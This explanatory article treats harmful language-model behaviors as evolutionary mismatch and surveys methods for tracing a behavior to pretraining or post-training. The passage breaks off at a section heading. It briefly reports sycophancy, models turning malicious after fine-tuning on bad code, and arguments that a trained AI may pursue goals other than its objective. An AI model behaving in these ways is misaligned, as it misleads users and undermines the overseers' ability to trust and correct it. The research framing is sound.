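# Pretraining-Adaptive Behaviors That Become Liabilities After Deployment: Where They Come From and How Well They Can Be Removed

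## What is evolutionary mismatch, and why apply it to language models?

In biology, evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped an organism in the environment where it evolved becomes harmful in a different one, as with the human taste for sugar. Language models also go through a change of environment. Developers first train them to predict ordinary text, much of it from the web, and then use them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of their bad habits may have developed because they helped with prediction. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain failures on simple tasks. Other bad habits may never have helped with prediction, and appear only because users type things that training hardly covered.

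### Mismatch in biology

In a classic case of mismatch, selection favored a trait in one environment, the environment then changed, and the trait now does harm. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) call the trait T, the ancestral environment E1 and the new environment E2.

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the human sweet tooth as a rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. Where food was scarce, sweetness marked ripe fruit and other high-calorie foods, and people who ate at once got the calories before the food was gone. The rule hasn't changed, but companies now mass-produce sweet food, and people who follow the rule have a higher risk of metabolic and heart disease. Adaptations typically take thousands of generations to evolve, so they can't keep up with a diet that changes within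 a few generations. Biologists call this delay adaptive lag.

Loggerhead sea turtle hatchlings are an example of mismatch in animals. After leaving the nest, they crawl toward short-wavelength light and away from dark raised shapes such as dunes, which leads them to the water on a natural beach but can lead them inland where there are street lamps and lit windows. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) analyzed six years of nest surveys on a brightly lit stretch of the Florida coast. At 377 (36%) of the 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged, at least five hatchlings left tracks in the wrong direction. About 39% of the disoriented hatchlings still reached the sea. The surveys included no unlit beach for comparison, so the 36% does not isolate the effect of artificial light. But disorientation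 was more common on nights with little moonlight, which is consistent with artificial light drawing hatchlings off course.

In both examples the surroundings changed over time while the species stayed where it was. An organism can also move, and Boise State University's *Evolutionary Mismatch*, a textbook chapter, counts that as mismatch too. A possible human case involves variants of a gene, APOL1, that protect against trypanosomes, the parasites behind sleeping sickness. The variants are common in African populations and among African Americans. In the United States, as Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, point out, carriers have a higher risk of kidney disease. (Kidney disease in the new place is not enough to prove the case. The variants' benefits must also have outweighed their costs in the old one.)

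Biologists disagree about how much the definition should take in. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, proposes a strict version. Let $W$ be fitness, where 1 means that an individual exactly replaces itself in the next generation. Mismatch then requires

$$W_{\text{ancestral}} > 1 \quad \text{and} \quad W_{\text{actual}} < 1 .$$

Lloyd and colleagues define mismatch more broadly, including traits that were neutral in E1, or even harmful in some other way, and counting damage to welfare as well as to fitness. Counting welfare matters even for the sweet tooth, which damages people's health, often late in life, without obviously pushing their number of children below replacement. It matters more for language models, which don't reproduce. The distinction between useful and merely harmless traits in E1 also separates bad habits that prediction rewarded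 from those it did not affect.

Plausible stories about the past are easy to invent, and critics of evolutionary explanation have long complained of "just-so stories". Lea and colleagues therefore ask for three kinds of evidence: that the condition is more common or more severe in the new environment, that a specific feature of that environment accounts for it, and that a known mechanism connects the feature to the condition. Research on heart disease provides good evidence of the first two kinds, but Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear cases of the third at the level of genes.

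### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The training program runs the model over an enormous body of text and penalizes it at each position according to the probability it gave to the token that really followed. The average penalty is the loss:

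$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective as a sum to maximize. Flipping the sign makes it a loss, and dividing by $T$ puts it in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token. The penalty is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 4.6 nats if it gave it one in a hundred, and zero if it gave it a probability of one.

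The formula has no term for truth or politeness. Suppose one in fifty replies to a certain kind of forum post is an insult. The model then gets the lowest average loss by giving insults a probability of one in fifty, and a model that gave them zero probability would do worse.

After each batch of text, the training program works out which small change to every weight would lower the loss fastest and takes a step that way:

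$$\theta \rightarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient $\nabla L$ because it points in the direction of steepest increase, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This training produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task.

Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of example answers. In preference optimization they use pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shift probability toward the better one. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers $x$, a scoring rule $R$ grades them, and training raises the expected score:

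$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}[R(x)]$$

The score can approximate human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Most commercial developers keep their training details secret, but a few groups publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two sizes, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Those nine days included repeated runs to find good settings, and computing time is a poor measure of how much each stage shapes behavior. The order of the post-training steps varies between models. Ettinger and colleagues did preference optimization before reinforcement learning, whereas Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) did it after in *Apertus 1.5*.

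Once the model is deployed for people to use, its weights normally stay fixed, and its task is no longer to continue random web pages. Pretraining fits the model to the statistics of language, but users have their own goals, a gap that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls an "objective mismatch".

### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

The biological terms line up with these stages roughly as follows.

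| In biology | In a language model |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | Gradient descent on the next-token loss |
| Trait (T) | A behavior, or the mechanism in the model that produces it |
| Ancestral environment (E1) | Pretraining text, and the task of predicting it |
| New environment (E2) | Deployment, with users' questions and tasks |

There is a decent case for the first row, though it looks like the weakest because gradient descent involves no births or deaths. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation doesn't need a population or reproduction, only variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough continuity for improvements to build up. A network in training has all of these. Its weights keep changing, they change fastest where the loss is steep and settle where it is low, and each step starts from where the last one ended. Fitness is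 then the loss with its sign reversed. Arthur concedes that the variation is not random, because the gradient steers it, and compares this with selective breeding. Training does seem closer to the work of a breeder who knows exactly what to select for than to natural selection.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a procedure that randomly mutates a network's weights and accepts or rejects each mutation according to its effect on the loss. They showed mathematically that, in the limit of small mutations, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. In their simulations, the correspondence also appeared with mutations of finite size. Blind variation plus selection can therefore follow the same path as a directed search. Real evolution, with its populations, sex and shifting ecology, is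 much more complicated than the procedure they analyzed.

The comparison is looser in how benefit and harm are measured. Biologists can usually use a single measure, fitness, to judge both that a trait used to help and that it now hurts. For a language model, the benefit in E1 is lower loss, while the harm in E2 is whatever users, developers or the public object to. A behavior can therefore be harmful in E2 even if it still lowers loss as much as it did before.

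Post-training has no clear counterpart either. It is a second round of selection, under different rules, between the ancestral environment and the new one, and it can create traits of its own. It also moves models away from what pretraining made them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, by how well they match human behavior. The average gap for the instruction-tuned models grew from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while base models kept improving. A harmful behavior in a finished chatbot could therefore come from either round. The boundary between the rounds is also blurring. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base-model training, so some of E2 is now part of E1.

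People also adapt by learning, which is much faster than genetic evolution. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution would take one step. Much of what a person does comes from that learning and only indirectly from selection. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly sets the weights that produce a model's behavior, so parallels with human instincts need some care.

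Deployment mostly resembles a move to a new environment, because the web pages the model was trained on still exist but the model is now used in a different setting. Change over time also contributes to the mismatch, because facts go out of date after developers collect the text.

Mismatch is in one respect easier to study in language models than in biology. Biologists can't go back and measure whether a taste for honey helped our ancestors have more children. With an open model like Olmo 3, researchers have the training text and copies of the model saved during training, so they can check whether a behavior lowered the loss and when it appeared.

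### Parts of a model, and two ways to change it

Nearly all current language models consist of a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to it. These additions come mainly from two kinds of components.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For the current token, it gives each token so far a weight, with the weights summing to one, then uses those weights to add a mix of information from those positions to the current token's vector. A neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how strongly the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the vector.

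A circuit is a small set of such parts and their connections that together produce a particular behavior. Say a text mentions "Dr. Okafor" once and later reaches "Dr." again. A head in an early layer marks each position with the token that came just before it. A head in a later layer relies on these marks. It gives most of its weight to the position marked "Dr." and copies the token there, so "Okafor" becomes the likely next word.

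Ablation means switching off part of a model. If the heads in a layer add $h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n$ to the vector, then ablating head 2 means replacing $h_2$ with zero, or with its average over many texts, every time the model runs. The other weights don't change. Researchers can also ablate a neuron, or a single connection between two parts, which is how some have tried to stop a model from producing toxic text. Ablation alone doesn't teach the model anything new, and researchers need to know which part to switch off.

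Fine-tuning requires no such knowledge. Developers collect examples of the behavior they want and train the model on them with gradient descent. In standard fine-tuning, any weight may change.

A head that helps produce insults may also help quote dialogue in a novel, and ablating it removes both contributions. Developers who use fine-tuning instead can protect the ability to quote dialogue by including examples of it, but they don't know in advance which weights will change or whether the mechanism that produces insults will remain in the model, unused.

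In at least one case, understanding an evolutionary mismatch led biologists directly to a fix. Some aquatic insects find water by the polarized light its surface reflects, so they also lay eggs on solar panels, which reflect polarized light even more strongly. Lloyd and colleagues describe how a team worked this out and added white, non-polarizing borders to the panels, which made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. The fix depended on knowing the cue, but someone who had found that cue by trial and error, without considering its evolutionary origin, could have added the same borders.

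It is similarly unclear whether knowing why a behavior arose in a language model helps in choosing how to remove it. Once researchers have found the circuit behind the behavior, its history may be of no further use. But that history may be a reason for caution if behaviors that were useful throughout pretraining turn out to share circuitry with abilities that everyone wants to keep.

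## How can a behavior that pretraining rewarded be told from one that only a shift brings out?

A behavior is pretraining-adaptive if a model without it would predict the training text worse. Researchers can in principle measure how much worse. For a shift-induced failure, the difference is about zero, because the inputs that trigger it hardly occur in the training text.

### The price of a behavior

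Let $L_{\text{with}}$ be the average loss of a model that has the behavior and $L_{\text{without}}$ the average loss of one that lacks it. If the behavior matters at a share $f$ of the tokens, and lacking it adds $d$ nats at each of them, then

$$\text{price} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \approx f \times d .$$

An invented example is the habit of continuing a text in the tone in which it began, so that an abusive thread gets another abusive reply. Suppose the habit helps with 1% of tokens, and a model without it has a loss 3 nats higher on each of them, which means it gives the right token about a twentieth of the probability that a model with the habit would. Removing the habit would then raise the average loss by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats per token.

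Suppose that a garbled username from a website's logs occurs once in every ten billion tokens, and that a model produces nonsense when a user types it. Even if the nonsense lowered the loss by 3 nats at every occurrence, it would lower the average loss by only 0.0000000003 nats per token, a hundred million times less than in the previous example.

The average change in pretraining loss when a behavior is removed can miss what a model learned from rare text. A training text of 5.9 trillion tokens, as for Olmo 3, would contain that username about 590 times, which may well be enough for a model to learn what usually follows it. If nonsense usually followed it, training did reward the nonsense, though very little. So researchers who find an average change near zero should also search the training text for the trigger.

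The product $f \times d$ is only approximate, because dropping a habit also lowers the loss wherever the habit would have been wrong. Suppose one forum reply in fifty is an insult, and each reply is a single token. Compared with a model that predicts the true rate, a model that gives insults a probability of one in 10,000 loses 5.3 extra nats on each insult, or 0.106 per reply on average. It also gains about 0.02 nats on each polite reply, so its net increase in loss is 0.086 nats per reply.

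In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring how much pretraining rewards a real behavior, copying from earlier in the text (as when "Okafor" follows "Dr." a second time). The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. They trained one model with a billion weights in the ordinary way and another on the same text, but ignored the second model's loss on any token that completed a repeated pair. A model can get those tokens, 31.7% of the total, right by looking up what came next last time. After 5,000 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the other. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, reached 2.70.

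On these figures, copying lowers the loss by about 1.1 nats per token, which is a very large effect but probably an overestimate. The second model learned to avoid copying, because in the text that counted toward its loss, the token after a repeated word was never the one that had followed that word before. Of the ten attention heads that attended most reliably to the token to be copied, six lowered its probability. A model that simply lacked the habit would have a loss below 3.76, though nobody knows how far below.

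### Two ways to lack a behavior

To measure how much performance a model loses without a behavior, researchers can ablate the part of a finished model responsible for it, or they can train a new model that never acquires it. The two methods can give very different results.

Ablation tends to exaggerate how much a component matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that ablation does. In deletion, later parts of the model lose information they needed. In spoofing, the replacement value misleads those parts, perhaps because they never received it in training. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best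 constant did only 11.1% as much damage as a zero and 33.0% as much as the component's average. They measured how far the predictions on such sentences moved from the intact model's, not how much the loss on pretraining text rose, but ablation will exaggerate that rise too.

Even when ablation replaces a part with the best constant, it leaves the other weights unchanged, and those weights developed alongside that part. A model trained without the behavior can find another way to do the same work. In principle, retraining can't reduce performance more than ablation does, because the ablated model is itself one of the models that lack the behavior, and the best of them must do at least as well. In practice, training may not find the best one, and a changed training rule may teach something extra, as it did with copying.

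Retraining a network without a trait can also improve its performance. Networks that classify images often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalized this selectivity during training. Accuracy rose by more than 2% in one network, even though such neurons look like an obvious part of how the network works. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, although removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2%. Gradient descent had evidently given the first network a conspicuous trait that made it less accurate.

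We can judge whether pretraining rewarded a behavior by how much worse a model performs when it is retrained without that behavior. Ablation serves a more practical purpose, which is to measure how much worse the finished model would perform if the part responsible were removed now.

### By-products, later training and mixtures

Some behaviors were not rewarded in pretraining themselves but are by-products of something that was. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) illustrates by-products with St Mark's in Venice. The builders wanted a dome, and resting it on rounded arches left a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, wherever two arches met beneath it. The spandrels are a by-product of that structure, although the mosaics in the four of them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them.

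Language models seem to have spandrels too. Şahin and colleagues found that the model with no reward for copying still had some heads that attended to the token to be copied. Such heads rely on previous-token marks, which are also useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test whether the marks alone could produce the pattern, the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer containing them into a network with random weights. The best head's share of attention on the right token rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded included two of the three strongest heads of this kind in the model without the reward. The effect is small, but it appeared in a network with no training after the inserted layer.

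To identify a by-product, researchers have to remove the behavior and keep the mechanism it came with. If the loss stays the same, and then rises when they remove the mechanism as well, the behavior was a by-product. Often nobody knows how to separate the two, so ablating the by-product raises the loss as much as ablating its mechanism, and the by-product looks adaptive.

Other behaviors come from post-training. For example, Eicher (2026) mentions in passing, in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, that fine-tuning a model on maliciously written code can make it behave badly on unrelated matters. The loss on pretraining text can't explain this. For behaviors like this, the same calculation works with the post-training objective, by measuring how much the score would fall, or the fine-tuning loss would rise, without the behavior. The bad behavior on unrelated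 matters might be a by-product here too, since the examples contained only code.

Pretraining and later training can also both reward the same behavior. Sycophancy is a likely case, if models first learn agreement from human conversation and preference training then strengthens it. For such behaviors, researchers need to measure how much each stage rewards the behavior rather than assign it to only one.

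A bad habit's presence in the base model shows that it arose by the end of pretraining, but not that pretraining rewarded it. Researchers can narrow down when it arose by testing copies of the model saved during training. Spandrels are also present in the base model, and so are leftovers from earlier in training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how models change during training, compares these leftovers to the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of common short word sequences, and some of what helps at that stage may be useless later. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 12 of the 128 heads became strong matchers early on and then weakened. How much a behavior helps can therefore change during training, and one that is useless in the finished model may have helped a good deal at step 2,000.

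### Adaptive stories and the trouble with traits

Gould and Lewontin's paper attacked biologists who divided an organism into traits and then thought up an advantage for each. In one study they criticized, a researcher put a stuffed male mountain bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive toward the dummy and their own mates the first time, and much less so later. The researcher concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognized the dummy by the second time, and that showing it to a male for the first time after laying would have shown which explanation was right. Their more basic objection was that biologists replaced each failed adaptive explanation with another, so no result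 could count against adaptation itself.

The performance penalty does better in this respect because it can be zero or negative, as it was for the selective neurons. Şahin and colleagues' third model also does what Gould and Lewontin asked for, by ruling out the explanation that the whole gap came from having fewer tokens to learn from.

Whether pretraining rewarded a behavior or only a shift brings it out depends on how the behavior is described, and it is hard to decide what counts as a trait. Gould and Lewontin's example is the chin, which looks like a thing with a purpose but results from two regions of the jaw growing at different rates. Loggerhead hatchlings that crawl toward street lamps are another example. Selection favored crawling toward light, but it could not have favored crawling inland toward a lamp, because ancestral beaches had no lamps. Similarly, a chatbot that insults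 a rude customer can be described as continuing in the tone of the text so far, which pretraining rewarded, or as insulting a customer while acting as a company's assistant, which pretraining text hardly covers.

One reasonable solution is to classify the rule the model follows, stated in terms that apply to both training text and deployment. If the model insults customers through the same mechanism that continues abusive threads, the behavior is pretraining-adaptive, even if the setting is new. "Shift-induced" then covers outputs that no rewarded rule explains. The classification therefore depends partly on knowing the mechanism, and the label is a guess when researchers don't know it.

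### Rewarded behaviors that stay useful

Most of what pretraining rewards, such as grammar and knowledge of the world, is what users want, so a behavior isn't a liability just because pretraining strongly rewarded it. The biological counterpart is what Egeland calls mismatch resistance. A trait is resistant to the extent that it has not been harmful, on balance, across the environments its bearers have lived in since it evolved. Egeland suggests that changeable environments produce such traits because they favor flexible responses over fixed ones. The immune system, for example, makes a wide variety of antibodies at random and keeps those that work, so it can deal with parasites it has never encountered. Past resistance is some evidence that a trait will remain resistant, but doesn't guarantee it.

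Pretraining text is about as varied as an environment can be, so on Egeland's account many of the abilities it rewards should remain useful in deployment. Copying mostly does, since users often want a name or a number repeated correctly. But Şahin and colleagues found a case where it hurts. They tested their models on 34 kinds of task, each with five worked examples in the prompt (a country and its capital, say, then a new country). With ordinary prompts, the model trained to copy averaged 20.6% correct and the other model 19.5%. When they made sure that the right answer was not among the examples, the scores were 15.1% and 22.1%. The model trained to copy was evidently taking answers from the examples. The other model had learned to avoid copying, which probably widened the gap. Still, a habit that pretraining strongly rewarded became a handicap after a fairly small change in the prompt,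 so harm in deployment needs to be measured separately from how much pretraining rewarded the behavior.

### Critics of the evolution analogy

Pope objects to using human evolution to predict how AI will behave. Pope argues that people today grew up and learned in the modern world, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one model trained on the savanna and then deployed in cities. This is a fair reason to distrust arguments from human behavior, but it weakens the classification less, because language model developers do train one set of weights and then run it on different inputs. Hatchlings fresh from the nest are also a better parallel than adult humans, because they have had almost no time to learn.

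Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution has no constant target. Among English peppered moths, it favored light coloring, then dark when factories blackened the cities, then light again when the air cleared. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait at the time. Sotala is responding to a common argument that an AI trained for one goal may end up pursuing another, just as humans use contraception although evolution optimized them for reproduction. A training objective stays fixed, so Sotala expects a trained system to keep doing what it was selected for more reliably than humans do.

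The fixed pretraining objective makes it easier to measure how much a behavior affects the loss, since a nat means the same at the start of pretraining as at the end. But a fixed objective can still reward harmful behavior, such as continuing abusive threads. The objective also changes once post-training begins. In the comments under the essay, Sotala accepts a weaker form of the argument, that a behavior, once formed, persists even when its consequences have changed, and the classification requires only this weaker claim.

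The best reply to all these critics is that researchers know a language model's objective, can sometimes search its training text, and can rerun training with one thing changed. Biologists can rerun evolution too, but mainly with fast-breeding organisms such as bacteria, or in simulations. *Phenotypic spandrel* (2015) describes simulated evolution of the networks that immune cells use to recognize molecules. Antagonism, in which some molecules weaken the response to others, kept appearing as a by-product, or spandrel, of the computation the cell has to perform. According to the paper, it is hard to be certain that a trait in nature is a spandrel without detailed historical data.

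How well the reply holds depends on the model. It holds well for small open models, although even Şahin and colleagues based their main results on a single run for each condition. With a large open model, researchers can search the training text and ablate parts of the model, but retraining it is usually too expensive. Outsiders can do none of this with most commercial models. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that companies rarely share copies of a model saved during training, even when they give some access to its internals, and that they share more than one run of a large model even less often. Claims about why a leading commercial chatbot behaves as it does therefore rest mostly on studies of smaller, related models. This is better evidence than biologists usually have, but the tradeoffs may differ in larger models.

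| Class | Price in pretraining loss | Deciding test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining-adaptive behavior | Clearly above zero | A model trained without the behavior, and otherwise alike, predicts the text worse |
| Shift-induced failure | About zero | The trigger is almost absent from the training text, and no rule that training rewarded explains the output |
| By-product | About zero for the behavior, above zero for its mechanism | Loss stays the same without the behavior but rises without the mechanism |
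| Behavior made in post-training | About zero | The base model lacks it; for a rewarded behavior, the post-training result gets worse without it |
| Mixture | Above zero | The base model has it in a weaker form, and it also has a price in post-training |

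## How do researchers find the training stage a behavior comes from?

Researchers can test the base model, test every copy saved during training, swap fine-tuning data between models, or retrain a model without the data they suspect. The evidence gets stronger in roughly that order, and the work takes more resources.

### Testing the base model

A behavior that the base model shows must have arisen by the end of pretraining. Failing to find the behavior in the base model is much weaker evidence that post-training created it, because base models often fail tests for unrelated reasons.

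Chat models receive each conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins. Many base models have never learned these markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Because gibberish contains no flattery or insults, a researcher could mistake this formatting failure for evidence that the base model produces neither.

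Even in plain text, a prompt's wording can change how often a base model refuses. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%. In the comments, its author reports that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of requests when the prompt had only a bare "User" and "Assistant" layout. When the author added a sentence at the top about a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused 100%, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Testing with only the bare layout would have made refusal look mostly like a product of post-training.

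To separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt format, researchers need to vary one at a time. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) did this for the way models talk about themselves, using eight pairs of base and tuned models. Base models added disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of answers. Tuned models did so in 36% without the chat template and 53% with it, so the change in weights accounts for 24 points of the difference and the template for 17. Claims to have feelings rose from 5.5% in base models to 15% in tuned models without the template, but fell to 1% with it. Tuning nearly tripled these claims on matched prompts, but comparing only the base models with the tuned models that used the template would suggest that tuning had suppressed them.

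*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested base models with the chat template, which Maczan did not do. It compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on predicting people's choices in bargaining and other games. When each model used its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. Base models still did better by about five to one when both models got plain text and when both got the chat template, so most of the advantage must come from the weights.

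Shapira and colleagues measured the probabilities the models gave to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", rather than asking the models to write anything. They excluded pairs in which either model gave those answers less than 80% of its total probability. Another option is to have both models finish a sentence, which *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out requires no skill at following instructions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of sycophancy, instead discards incoherent answers from base models. This is sensible, but the remaining answers may come disproportionately from the easier questions.

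A base model may also have picked up a habit that another model acquired in post-training, because recent web text contains many chatbot conversations. *Base LLMs refuse too* therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers can't do this check with newer models.

### Testing every checkpoint

Testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, also shows how a behavior changes after it first appears. For example, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks unintended behaviors that Tülu 3, an open family of models, learned from its supervised fine-tuning data. Later training stages strengthened some of these behaviors and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

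A behavior may first appear at a later training stage than the one that created the internal representation it depends on. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well OLMo-2-7B recalls information from earlier in a prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, and the model failed 58 times after supervised fine-tuning. But a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal vectors, was already 79% accurate on the base model. The base model evidently held much of the information but didn't use it well. Fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy to 95%, so it may have improved both the representation and how the model used it.

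Each stage also starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so a single sequence of checkpoints can't separate a stage's own effects from those it inherits. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five routes: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by preference optimization, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. The stage researchers trace sycophancy to seems to depend on what they measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* finds the behavior well established before preference optimization, while *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives in on.

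Researchers can also look for a behavior in a model's internal vectors at different checkpoints. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model. At each checkpoint, they had the model write about a character with the trait and a character with its opposite. They kept the texts that were coherent and in character, averaged the model's internal vectors over each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction called a persona vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's internal vectors while it answered neutral questions, and measured whether the trait became stronger.

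Directions that worked appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, because the method requires a model that can already write coherent text. Humor emerged much more slowly and was barely present by the end. Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining. Identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones in so many dimensions score close to 0. The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

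Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms these traits because they help with prediction, and that post-training only adjusts their strength. This is plausible, since a model has to represent cruelty to predict a villain's lines, though it can do that without being cruel to users. The experiment shows when researchers could first steer the model toward a trait, which may be long before the model shows that trait unprompted. The team also didn't measure how much the loss rises without the steering direction, so that direction could still be a by-product of something else.

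In other tests, researchers copy weights or attention patterns from one checkpoint to another, or train a probe on the finished model and apply it to the base model.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by experiment. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both models' instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's was Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. A behavior that comes from the instruction data should appear in both models when they are fine-tuned on that data, while one that comes from pretraining should appear in the same base model whichever dataset is used.

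They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models. To save money, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices without changing the original weights.

The behaviors were 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment known from human psychology. Each test compares two versions of a prompt. For anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, one version asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a new testing protocol. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if the model shifts its answers as people tend to and zero if the added element makes no systematic difference.

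Chance affected the results considerably. Three OLMo models tuned on the same Tulu-2 data with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the original tuned models' scores (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and measured how well the vectors formed groups. One of their measures is the silhouette score, which for a single model is

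$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping the models by base model gave an average of 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. With longer vectors of 6,000 scores, one for each scenario, the first two figures were 0.066 and 0.034. An algorithm that sorted these longer vectors into two groups without being told anything about the models reproduced the split by base model with two exceptions.

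The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but neither grouped the models tightly. When models were grouped by base model, the average distance between their 32-score vectors was about 11% smaller within groups than between them. When they were grouped by instruction data, it was about 4% smaller. The pattern also varied between biases. The table gives averages over the three seeds for belief bias on valid arguments (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains).

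| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Loss aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Belief bias varied with the base model, consistent with Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion. Loss aversion seems to have varied with the finetuning data, and all six models tuned on Tulu-2 had positive scores for it. With 32 biases and so much noise, one or two might show this pattern by chance. Still, a result about biases in general is weak evidence about where any particular bias comes from.

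OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here means everything fixed before fine-tuning, not just the training text. A check on six models that other groups had tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B reduces this concern, because those two base models are much more alike. Grouping by base model again did better, with a silhouette score of 0.096 against 0.014.

### What would count against a latent bias

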